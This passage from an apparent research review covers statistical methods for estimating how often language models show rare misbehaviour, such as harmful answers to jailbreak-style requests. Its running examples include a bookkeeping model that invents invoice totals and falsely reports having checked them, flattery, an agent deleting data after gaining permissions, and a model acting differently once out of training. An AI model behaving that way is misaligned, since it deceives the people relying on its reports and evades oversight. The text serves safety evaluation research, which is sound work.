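Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, in twelve combinations of model, judge and method of varying the prompt. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the results of 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. SABER's largest error across the twelve combinations was about 6 points. In one test on GPT-4.1 mini, 75.2 percent of requests produced a harmful answer within 1,000 attempts, while SABER had predicted 74.3 percent and the obvious method 63.4 percent. Each attempt could use a new variation of the prompt as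 well as a new answer, so the probabilities reflect chance in both.

The results are impressive for a tenfold extrapolation, but they don't cover rare behavior. In all twelve tests, more than 70 percent of requests had drawn a harmful answer by the thousandth attempt. Going from 100 rollouts to a million would be a 10,000-fold extrapolation, and it would depend on prompts that had produced no hits in the sample. The Beta distribution also implies that every prompt will eventually produce a hit. If some prompts have a probability of exactly zero, for instance because truncation removes a token the behavior needs, SABER will overstate the risk at very large N. α and β also describe a particular set of prompts, so a tester who changes the set must fit them again.

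*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same problem. It uses 1 to 100 samples per prompt to predict results for up to 1,000, and checks the predictions against 10,000 held-back samples per prompt. Researchers have still checked such predictions only at scales far below the number of prompts that a public service receives.

Feng and colleagues also found a ranking reversal like the one between Llama and Qwen. One method of varying the prompts did worse than another on a single attempt but overtook it at 15 attempts. A ranking that is correct at one sample size can therefore be wrong at the sample size that matters in use.

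### What selection adds

Repeated sampling counts all the rollouts, whereas best-of-N sampling keeps only the one that scores highest on a chosen measure. Companies and researchers commonly use best-of-N to improve a model's answers by keeping the most helpful of several drafts. A tester can instead keep the most flattering or most deceptive of 1,000 answers.

Best-of-N selection is most useful for behavior that comes in degrees. If the judge scores flattery from 1 to 10, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will show roughly the model's one-in-a-thousand extreme, even if no answer is blatant enough to count as a hit. The selected answer is real model output, but it is very unrepresentative because it outranks a fresh answer to the same prompt about 99.9 percent of the time.

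The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far selection moves the answers away from the model's own distribution. To calculate it, one divides each answer's probability after selection by its probability before, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over the selected answers. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for logarithms to base 2.

For best-of-N sampling the calculation is short. Rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given one. For an ordinary rollout, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N rollouts has a rank below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so the density at rank u is N × u^(N−1). This density is also the factor by which selection has multiplied the answer's probability. Its logarithm is ln N + (N − 1) × ln u, and the average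 of ln u over selected answers is −1/N. The divergence is therefore

ln N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had given it as the exact value. The calculation assumes that ranks vary smoothly, which fails when single answers have a sizeable probability. If a model can only answer "yes" or "no", each half the time, selecting for "yes" can at most raise its probability from one half to one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), even with a million rollouts. The expression is accurate when the sample is unlikely to contain the same answer twice, as is usual for long texts.

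For a million rollouts, the limit is 13.8 − 1, or about 12.8 nats (18.5 bits). It grows by only about 3.3 bits for every tenfold increase in N. Choosing the best of 10 answers involves at most about 2 bits of selection, and choosing the best of 100 at most about 5.

A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin, so a tester who keeps the best of a million answers can in effect dictate about 18 even choices. Suppose a model writes a short story and at twenty points chooses between two equally likely words, one crueler than the other. Any particular sequence of choices has a probability of about one in a million, so a tester who searches a million stories for the one that always uses the crueler word has a good chance of finding it. The tester could have found the gentlest story, or any particular mixture, just as easily, so the cruelty of the chosen story comes from the search.

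But eighteen bits are very few compared with the information in a long text. Suppose the bookkeeping model produces, once in a million rollouts, a report that invents a plausible total for an unopened invoice, adjusts the other figures to match and explains the adjustment. A million pages of random letters would contain no such report. Selection can explain why the model started on this deception, but the skill to carry it out must come from the model. A best-of-N result is therefore stronger evidence of what a model can do than of how it tends to behave.

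A report on a best-of-N result has to give N, or readers can't tell how much of the effect is due to selection. Also giving the total number of hits is even better, because one hit in a million rollouts and 5,000 hits in a million could both produce the same alarming example. Readers also need to know which measure the tester selected on, because the answer kept is the one the judge scored highest, and a very high score can mean either that the behavior is extreme or that the judge made a large error.

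### False alarms among a million answers

A judge that is right 99.99 percent of the time is much too unreliable for finding behavior that occurs once in a million rollouts. Suppose the judge never misses a real hit but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. In a million rollouts, the tester should expect one real hit and 100 false flags. If the tester picks one flagged answer at random as the "best" of the million, it will be a false alarm about 99 times in 100. More rollouts don't improve these odds, because ten million would produce about ten real hits and 1,000 false flags. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the same point about searches for correct solutions, where extra computation can't separate real successes from false ones if the checker is imperfect.

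False alarms distort the results even more when the tester counts prompts with at least one flagged answer, because the formula at the start of this section then applies to the judge's mistakes as well as to the model's behavior. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers. With 50 answers per prompt, it would mark about 39.5 percent of prompts as failures even if the model had never failed.

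Companies that monitor social media face the same arithmetic. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If the true share is p, the judge catches a fraction r of real cases, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the measured share is

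m = r × p + f × (1 − p)

When p is small, the second term takes over. At a true share of 0.1 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, about half of all flags are false. In principle, a tester who knows r and f can solve for the true value:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

This correction works for Pinterest's purposes but not for one-in-a-million behavior. If f is one in 10,000, the tester would have to subtract a number a hundred times larger than the rate they want to measure. Measuring f precisely enough, with a standard error of one in a million, would take about 100 million harmless answers with reliable human labels.

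*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares several judges with human labels. On one of its two datasets, the lowest false-positive rate is 5.8 percent, which would mean 58,000 false flags in a million harmless answers. But these datasets come from attempts to get round safeguards and probably contain many borderline answers. A judge should make far fewer mistakes on a million plain refusals, so a false-positive rate measured on one kind of answer may not apply to another.

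Angell and colleagues used the judge from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave an average score of 0.035 to answers that people had rated completely harmless. We can't tell from this average how often the judge mistakenly scores a harmless answer past the 0.75 cut-off, because either many slightly raised scores or a few badly wrong ones could produce it.

The results for Olmo-3-7B are more informative. If the judge had wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 across all requests, about 63 percent of the requests would have received at least one flag. Only 17.9 percent did, so the judge's average error rate on Olmo's answers must have been well below that. But a uniform error rate of one in 50,000 would produce the entire 17.9 percent without a single harmful answer. To produce Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percent in the same way, the judge's error rate would have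 to be nearly seven times as high. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two models, unless Llama's answers confuse the judge much more. The finding that repeated sampling exposes many more prompts looks sound, but the exact figure for the safest model is open to doubt.

The simplest remedy is for people to read what the judge flags. In the example above, they would read 101 answers instead of a million, which would take an afternoon. Human labels contain mistakes too. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers re-examined 84 answers on which an automated judge and a human labeler had disagreed, and saw only the request and the answer. They sided with the judge on 2 of the 10 answers counted as its false alarms and on 16 of the 74 counted as its misses. Some disagreements also come from how the behavior is defined. Dobi and colleagues report that the answers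 their judge wrongly flags are rarely benign and usually fall close to the written policy's boundary.

Adding a second judge is cheaper than having people read the answers. If two judges each wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag the same harmless answer only once in 100 million. But language models tend to share weaknesses, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges with the same blind spots can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. It also recommends remeasuring a judge's error rates whenever the model under test changes, because stronger models more often produce wrong answers that pass a fixed check.

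Having people read the rollouts a judge flags does not recover the hits it misses. Broadwater and Broadwater's judge caught 76 percent of the failures in their check. With such a judge, a tester needs about four million rollouts, instead of three million, for a 95 percent chance of catching a one-in-a-million behavior.

Testers can avoid many false alarms by choosing behavior that an ordinary program can partly check. In the bookkeeping test, a program can compare the log with the list of twelve invoices and discard every rollout in which the model opened them all. If the model leaves an invoice unopened in one rollout out of 1,000, the judge has to assess only about 1,000 reports from a million rollouts. At a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the judge would raise a false alarm in about one in ten tests of that size.

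## How can a probability be estimated when the event almost never appears?

Even with a judge that makes no mistakes, a tester who finds only a few hits has a rough idea of the probability at best. If a behavior has the elicitation probability p, then n independent rollouts produce np hits on average, and the count varies from test to test with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative error:

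relative error = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

For rare behavior, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the expected number of hits, meaning rollouts that show the behavior. A relative error of 10 percent requires 100 expected hits, which means 100 million rollouts for a one-in-a-million behavior and 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion behavior. Halving the error requires four times as many rollouts.

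An exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of probabilities compatible with an observed count. If a tester sees 10 hits in 10,000 rollouts, the estimated probability is 0.001. The lower end of the 95 percent interval is the probability at which 10 or more hits would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper end is the probability at which 10 or fewer would occur just as rarely. The interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018, so even with 10 hits, the upper end is nearly four times the lower.

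A test with no hits at all gives an upper bound. The chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^n, and setting it to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean rollouts, for example, the bound is 0.003.

The bound means that any probability above 3/n would have produced a clean test less than 5 percent of the time. The actual probability need not be close to 3/n and may well be zero. The bound also applies to only one prompt at a time. If a tester ran 1,000 rollouts on each of 500 prompts that all had a probability of 0.003, about 25 of the prompts would come out clean by chance.

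### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gets round the shortage of hits by drawing rollouts from a different model, the proposal model, which shows the behavior often. The tester then corrects for the change. Let P(o) be the original model's probability of producing the rollout o, and Q(o) the proposal model's. Multiplying and dividing each term of the elicitation probability by Q(o) leaves the sum unchanged:

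p = Σ P(o) × B(o) = Σ Q(o) × [P(o) / Q(o)] × B(o)

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal model's rollouts. The tester can therefore draw n rollouts from the proposal model, give each hit the weight P(o)/Q(o), add up the weights and divide by n. If the proposal model makes a particular hit 1,000 times more likely, that hit gets a weight of 1/1,000.

Suppose the bookkeeping model makes false reports in two ways. In one rollout per million it claims to have checked all twelve invoices, and in nine per million it makes up a total for an invoice it never opened. The true probability of a false report is then 10 in a million. The tester draws 1,000 rollouts from a proposal model that makes each kind of false report a quarter of the time.

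| Form of false report | Probability in the original | Probability in the proposal model | Weight of each hit | Expected hits | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 0.000004 | 250 | 0.001 |
| Made-up total | 0.000009 | 0.25 | 0.000036 | 250 | 0.009 |

The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct answer, 0.00001. The relative error is about 5 percent. Plain counting would need about 44 million rollouts to be as accurate.

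The table treats each form of false report as a single text, but each form has countless wordings, and the weight of a text is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2 percent on each token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 200-token answer changes by a factor of about 50. Much of the work on importance sampling for language models aims to limit how much these weights vary.

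### When the proposal model misses a form of the behavior

The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can produce every hit that the original model can. But if the proposal model produces some of those hits too rarely, the estimate is useless.

Suppose the proposal model makes the bare claim in half of its rollouts and a made-up total only once in 100,000. A test of 1,000 rollouts then yields about 500 hits, usually all bare claims with a weight of 0.000002 each. The resulting estimate is one in a million, ten times too low. About one test in 100 also includes a made-up total, which has a weight of 0.9 and raises the estimate to about 0.0009, ninety times too high. The average over many tests is right, but no single test comes close to it. In the other 99 tests, the tester would have no reason to suspect a problem, because there are many hits and they all have the same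 weight.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error in a formula:

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

r is the share of the proposal model's rollouts that are hits. D is a chi-square divergence that measures how much the proposal model changes the relative frequencies of the different hits. Both proposal models in the example have r = 0.5. For the proposal model in the table, D is 0.64, so the bracket is 2.28 and the error is about 5 percent. For the lopsided one, D is about 40,500 and the error is about 900 percent, which is barely better than plain counting with the same 1,000 rollouts.

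The perfect proposal model would produce only hits, in the same proportions as the original. Every hit would then have weight p, so a single rollout would give p exactly. Nobody can build this model without already knowing p. Estimating D from the sampled rollouts doesn't solve the problem either, because the neglected hits contribute most to D and seldom appear in the sample.

### The first experiments on language models

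Wu and Hilton posed this problem for language models in 2024 and called it low probability estimation. Their models ran at temperature zero, so they used importance sampling on the inputs instead of the answers. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, so few that simply counting how often a target token appeared would almost always give zero.

Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing inputs. The first raises the probability of each input token separately, according to how much the token seems to contribute to the target token's logit. The second takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together. The first method did better on the smallest models and the second on larger ones, where they think interactions between tokens matter more.

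They also tested activation extrapolation, which doesn't search for hits. This method records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token. The most successful version splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield more than four billion artificial activations. It performed better than plain counting but worse than importance sampling.

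Wu and Hilton still think it could be useful, because some behavior is too hard to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function used in cryptography. Finding an input that gives a particular output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would fail, but one can still calculate the output's probability by treating the function as random. A similar difficulty could arise with a model that behaves well until it detects signs that it is no longer in training, if testers can't reproduce those signs.

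Later researchers have mostly turned to complete answers sampled at random from a fixed prompt. Their methods estimate the probability that a single prompt elicits the behavior, but don't show how to turn that into a rate for a whole deployment.

### Steering a model toward the behavior

Angell and colleagues make their proposal model by steering, which means shifting the model's internal activations during generation to make the behavior more common. Strong steering produces more hits, but it also produces text that the original model would hardly ever generate, which makes the weights erratic. They therefore keep the proposal model close to the original in two ways. They mix the original's token probabilities into those of the steered model, so that any text the original could generate remains possible. They also steer only the opening of the answer and let the original model complete it.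 After the switch, each token has the same probability under both models, so the later factors in the weight are all 1.

The error depends on the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point. Angell and colleagues tried combinations of the three on a tenth of their harmful requests, chose the combination that seemed closest to the perfect proposal model, and used it for all the requests.

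They then compared estimates from 1,000 rollouts of the proposal model with counts from 10,000 rollouts of the original, using the same 313 requests and five models as in their repeated-sampling test. Most of the estimates agreed well with the counts. Across their experiments, importance sampling matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer rollouts, and 500 rollouts were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. At that rate, plain counting with 500 rollouts would find no hits about 95 percent of the time. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered the user or made up facts in answer to harmless but leading prompts. Flattery was much rarer, and importance sampling had a larger advantage there.

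These checks don't cover very rare outputs, because the comparison left out every request that had no hits in the 10,000 ordinary rollouts. Some of the reported estimates are far below one in 10,000, such as a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² that Phi-4 answers one request harmfully. Counting hits can't confirm such a figure, and the estimate would be much too low if the proposal model missed the main form of harmful answer. The method does have some indirect support. When the team reworded requests, the versions with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner under ordinary sampling.

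Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's false alarms. On average they raise the estimate as much as in plain counting, but in a small sample the increase comes in jumps. If the original model almost always refuses and the proposal model refuses half the time, refusals have an average weight of about 2. One wrongly flagged refusal of that weight among 500 rollouts would raise the estimate by 0.004, which is forty times the true probability if that probability is one in 10,000.

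The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't apply it to most commercial models. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend it to models that reason before answering and to longer conversations, but the weight would then be a product over many more tokens and would be harder to control.

### Training a proposal model

Steering relies on examples of the behavior, which a tester may not have if the behavior is very rare. Iterative Unalignment, the method Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids the need for examples by training an altered version of the model.

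In each round of training, the altered model generates a batch of texts, and the training adjusts the model's weights to raise a stand-in score and limit a penalty. The stand-in score rises as the model gets closer to the behavior, even in texts that don't show it. The penalty measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's, over the whole vocabulary and at every step of the text. The software strengthens the penalty if the importance weights become too uneven, and otherwise relaxes it to let the behavior become more common. After training, the tester draws fresh rollouts from the altered model and reweights them as usual.

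The stand-in score doesn't have to match the behavior exactly. If the behavior is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the score could reward the deletion command alone. Making the score too broad only wastes some rollouts, since many won't be hits, but making it too narrow is more dangerous because training then misses some forms of the behavior and the estimate fails, as in the example of the made-up totals.

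Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events in two models, GPT-2 Small with about 120 million parameters and Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. In most cases, the event was the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. The true probabilities of such events are unusually easy to establish because every rollout provides some evidence, even if the token never appears. For each rollout, one can add up the probabilities that the model gives the token at each step until the token appears or the rollout ends. About a million rollouts were enough to measure a probability of 4 in a billion with a relative error of 0.74 percent.

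For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 rollouts to estimate the probability within a factor of ten in 95 percent of runs. Plain counting needed about 92 million. Training each proposal model took another 38,400 rollouts, plus the compute to update the weights. Even including this training, the method used over 800 times less compute on average than plain counting at every accuracy level and text length shown for these events. The rarest events in the study had probabilities of about one in a billion.

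An estimate within a factor of ten is imprecise, but it may be good enough when we otherwise wouldn't know whether a behavior happens once in a million rollouts or once in a billion. With only 128 rollouts after training, 95 percent of estimates for GPT-2 Small events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

The method saved much less compute on more complicated events. When three given words had to appear in a fixed order, it reduced compute by a factor of at most 35 compared with counting, and when they could appear in any order, by a factor of at most 11. For the most common of these events, with a probability of 0.0066, it used 256 rollouts where counting used 455, but training raised its total compute to about 150 times that of counting. A false report in the bookkeeping test can take many forms, so it resembles the events with several words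 more than it resembles a single token. It also has no obvious stand-in score, whereas a single token's score is its own log-probability. The 800-fold saving is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on realistic misbehavior in a large model.

### Sampling only the original model

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique from statistical physics that needs only the model's completions. The technique cuts a finished text at a random point and has the original model generate a new ending. If the new text scores higher on the property of interest, it replaces the old one. A lower-scoring text is accepted only some of the time, and less often the larger the drop. After many repetitions, the texts drift toward extreme scores.

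The procedure starts with a weak preference for high scores and strengthens it in stages. Dorman and colleagues use a form of importance sampling to combine the texts from all the stages. Because the preference depends only on the score, the tester doesn't need to know the original model's probabilities, which cancel out of the weights. The technique could therefore work on closed models, if the service lets testers continue a partly written answer.

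Dorman and colleagues tested the technique on a very small model trained on children's stories and measured how often it produced text that was hard to read. The technique reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than 4.2 million ordinary completions could measure, using the same number of generated tokens. The most extreme texts were often bizarre repetitions, such as a character's name that went on to repeat the syllable "ru" more than fifty times. The model gave these texts a high probability even though nothing like them appeared in its training data. Letting the runs continue for twice as long changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full size, so they conclude only that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

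Yang and colleagues later tried this technique on five of their token events, giving it somewhat more computing time than their own method. Its estimate was accurate for an event with a probability of 6 in 10,000 and about a third too low for one with a probability of roughly 1 in 90,000. For the three rarer events, it found no hits and returned zero. They did not tune its settings for each event, so it might do better with tuning.

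Liu, Didier and colleagues also sample only the original model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026), but they intervene while the answers are still incomplete. The model starts many answers at once, each with an equal share of the total weight. Every few tokens, the software pauses and groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to lead to the behavior. It copies answers in small groups and drops answers from large ones until the groups are about the same size. Each group keeps its total weight, which its members share equally. The original model then continues all the answers.

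For example, suppose that 2 of 100 partial answers look promising and 98 look ordinary. After the adjustment, there are 50 of each. The 50 promising answers share a weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and the 50 ordinary ones share 0.98, or 0.0196 each. If five of the promising answers and none of the ordinary ones end in a false report, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. The estimate is correct on average no matter how the software sorts the answers, but bad sorting makes it noisier.

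Liu and colleagues first sort partial answers by the model's internal activations, because the first few words rarely contain enough for a judge to score. Later in the answer, they sort by the judge's score. In their main test of a rare event, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story with a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. The best version of their method was 2.16 times as efficient as plain counting, while a version that sorted by the judge's score alone was 0.38 times as efficient. Outside testers can't see a closed model's internal activations, so they can't use them for sorting.

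Single estimates remained very uncertain. The best version used 14,336 rollouts per estimate, and the standard deviation across 40 estimates was larger than the probability itself. The average of the 40 estimates was within about 4 percent of the reference value, but that value is based on only about 13 hits in a million ordinary rollouts. The exact binomial interval for 13 hits gives a range of roughly 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, so the 4 percent difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the reference value.

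The method of Angell and colleagues did worse in this test, with estimates that varied more than those from plain counting would have, although the developers of a rival method again ran the comparison. Liu and colleagues also report that their method was more accurate than that one on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, but the probabilities there ranged from 0.0025 to 0.04. Plain counting with the same 1,024 rollouts works reasonably well for most of that range.

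Weighted Ensemble has a clear advantage when the definition of the behavior changes. In one test, Liu and colleagues drew their rollouts and then lowered the threshold for a toxic story, which raised the reference probability from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. The best versions of their method reused the same rollouts and stayed within about 2 percent of the new reference value. Two methods with proposal models gave estimates about 60 percent too low, because those models concentrated on stories that met the old definition. A tester could therefore keep the existing rollouts after deciding, halfway through a project, that "the invoices look fine" should count as a false report.

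Both techniques depend on signs that an answer is getting closer to the behavior. Dorman and colleagues note that if the measured property is almost always exactly zero, the procedure has nothing to guide it, and testers need a smoother measure that correlates with the property. If a false report depends on one very unlikely token and the text before that token looks the same in every rollout, neither sorting partial answers nor rewriting endings can help much.

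### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Developers often have a version of a model with less safety training, in which harmful answers are common. A method from 2026 called Logit Path Extrapolation estimates the original model's rate from a series of mixtures of the two. Both models compute logits for the next token, and the software draws the token from the blend

α × (original's logits) + (1 − α) × (variant's logits)

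The blend is the less safe variant at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. The tester measures how often the blend shows the behavior at several values of α, plots the logarithm of the rate against α, and extends the line to α = 1. If the rate is 10 percent at α = 0.4, 1 percent at 0.6 and 0.1 percent at 0.8, the line gives an estimate of 0.01 percent for the original model. The test fitted the line only to rates below 50 percent, because the relationship was close to a straight line there.

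The test used harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, had refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these requests drew at least one harmful answer in 100,000 rollouts, and the others drew none. Logit Path Extrapolation distinguished the two groups as well as plain sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. It also beat importance sampling, but the proposal model in that comparison was the less safe variant without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

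The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking requests by risk. A method can rank them perfectly and still underestimate every probability by a factor of ten. The straight line is also only a pattern observed in one pair of models. More rollouts let the tester measure the line more precisely, but the prediction will still be wrong if the true curve bends before α = 1.

One reader objected that the variant may misbehave in different words from the original. In the reader's example, the less safe variant often insults users with "numbskull" and almost never with "buffoon", while the original uses "numbskull" once in a million rollouts and "buffoon" once in 100,000. Moving toward the variant makes "numbskull" more common and leaves "buffoon" rare, so the line gives an estimate of one in a million, but the true rate of insults is eleven times higher. This weakness, which importance sampling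 also has, is hard to detect because the points can lie on a perfect line for the insult that the two models share.

The reader suggested limiting how much the blend can raise any token's probability. With a limit of 2, a token with a probability of 0.001 in the original could rise only to 0.002. Multiplying the limits over a whole answer gives a ceiling on how much more likely any behavior can become. That ceiling is very high for long answers (2¹⁰⁰ for 100 tokens) unless the software raises probabilities only at the few tokens where it makes a difference and follows the original elsewhere. Such a rule would prevent the variant from obscuring the original's own forms of misbehavior, but nobody has yet shown that the straight-line pattern still holds under it.

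### How to score an estimate that may be zero

The choice of error measure can determine which method looks best. One common measure is the squared relative error, which is 81 for an estimate ten times too high but never above 1 for an estimate that is too low, even an estimate of zero. Yang and colleagues found that, by this measure, the largest improvement over plain counting came on an event for which the estimates were scattered and mostly too low. They instead report the 95th percentile of the error in powers of ten, which treats tenfold underestimates and overestimates alike and counts an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

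Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate e is

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate gives 1.4, which is sensible if missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. But the loss is undefined when the estimate e is zero, as it often is for rare events. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester of a real model doesn't have.

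In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a family of losses. Each loss is the integral of (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) as t runs from the true probability p to the estimate, and the small constant ε keeps it finite at zero. The exponent α is unrelated to the blend in the previous method. It sets the relative penalties for underestimates and overestimates, and a value above about 1.5 penalizes underestimates more. Setting ε = 0 and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

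They used these losses to compare Wu and Hilton's methods with a new one that divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A probability of one in a million, for example, could be the product of six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the internal activations that came closest to producing the target token, copies them and varies the copies slightly. Because it works on activations instead of texts, it is less likely to return zero than a search for inputs, but it depends on a fitted description of what the model's activations normally look like.

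When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the new method beat the strongest older one on two of the three small models and nearly tied it on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's method of recombining activations often did best, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that testers looking for catastrophic failures may prefer the method that tends to overestimate, while those who can't tolerate many false alarms may prefer the less biased one.

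## How well do rare-behavior rates from tests predict deployment?

A developer can't predict how often a model will misbehave in public use from the elicitation probability of one prompt, however precisely it is measured. A test may have too few prompts to include the worst ones, or its prompts may be unlike those that users send. Jones and colleagues address the first problem by using between a hundred and a thousand prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of prompts of the same kind. Researchers at OpenAI have worked on the second by testing new models on real conversations that users had with older ones.

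### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts ("query" is their word for a prompt). The behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, so it counts the prompts that bring out the behavior routinely. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one hit when the model answers each of the n prompts once:

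aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Worst-query risk, behavior frequency and aggregate risk can differ greatly for the same model. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million elicitation probability, the worst-query risk is negligible and the behavior frequency is zero, but the aggregate risk is 63 percent.

In practice, much of the risk comes from the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one prompt in n has an elicitation probability at or above it. A tester with 1,000 prompts can estimate Q(100) directly from the results, because ten prompts reach that threshold. The tester has to forecast Q(100,000), because 1,000 prompts are too few to measure it.

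### A line through the ten highest scores

The tester first estimates the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test and converts it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of 10⁻⁶ has a score of about −2.6, one of 10⁻⁴ about −2.2, and one of 0.5 about 0.4. The score grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

The tester then takes the ten highest scores and notes what share of the test prompts score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the share is 1/1,000 for the highest score, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on down to 10/1,000. An ordinary least-squares fit gives a straight line:

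ln(share) = a × ψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. To forecast Q(n), the tester sets the share to 1/n, solves for ψ and converts it to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). On this line, −ln p follows a power law in n, so every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as record floods. Under one of its main theorems, if the distribution of the largest of many independent draws settles into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the share of draws above a high level falls roughly exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of the share is roughly a straight line. The theorem doesn't establish that these scores belong to the Gumbel family, or that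 ten prompts out of 1,000 are far enough into the tail for the line to hold. Jones and colleagues support the choice with an analogy to the power laws seen in language model training, and otherwise rely on how well the forecasts turn out.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts for false reports. The tenth-highest elicitation probability, which marks the top 1 percent, is 10⁻⁶. The highest, which marks the top 0.1 percent, is 10⁻⁴. Using only these two points to draw the line keeps the arithmetic short. Between them, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third. The forecast extends this pattern, so −ln p falls by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

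| One prompt in | −ln p | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 0.065 | forecast |

If the developer had sampled only one answer per prompt, the test would almost certainly have found nothing. Yet the forecast implies that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce a false report about once in 60 tries.

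The same line gives the other two measures. The behavior frequency is about one prompt in 51,000 at a probability threshold of 0.01, and about one in 2.4 billion at a threshold of 0.5. Averaged over the whole curve, p is about 1.3 in a million, so a deployment of a million prompts would have an aggregate risk of about 74 percent, even though its worst prompt would lead to a false report only 6.5 percent of the time.

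More than nine tenths of that average comes from prompts rarer than one in 1,000, so the aggregate risk depends almost entirely on the extrapolated part of the line. The aggregate risk also depends heavily on a few measurements. If the highest probability in the test had been 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 0.0003, about fifty times lower. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

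The line also rises without limit, so it implies that a large enough set of prompts will contain one that elicits the behavior nearly every time, however safe the test prompts look. As with SABER, the forecast will be too high for very large deployments if something in the system makes the behavior impossible.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 prompts meant to draw out information about it. They split the prompts into small test sets and larger simulated deployments. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

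The log-normal baseline, used for comparison, fits a normal curve to all the scores in the test instead of a line to the top ten, so the many ordinary prompts determine the forecast for the few dangerous ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. Its last two rows come from a second experiment, on misaligned choices.

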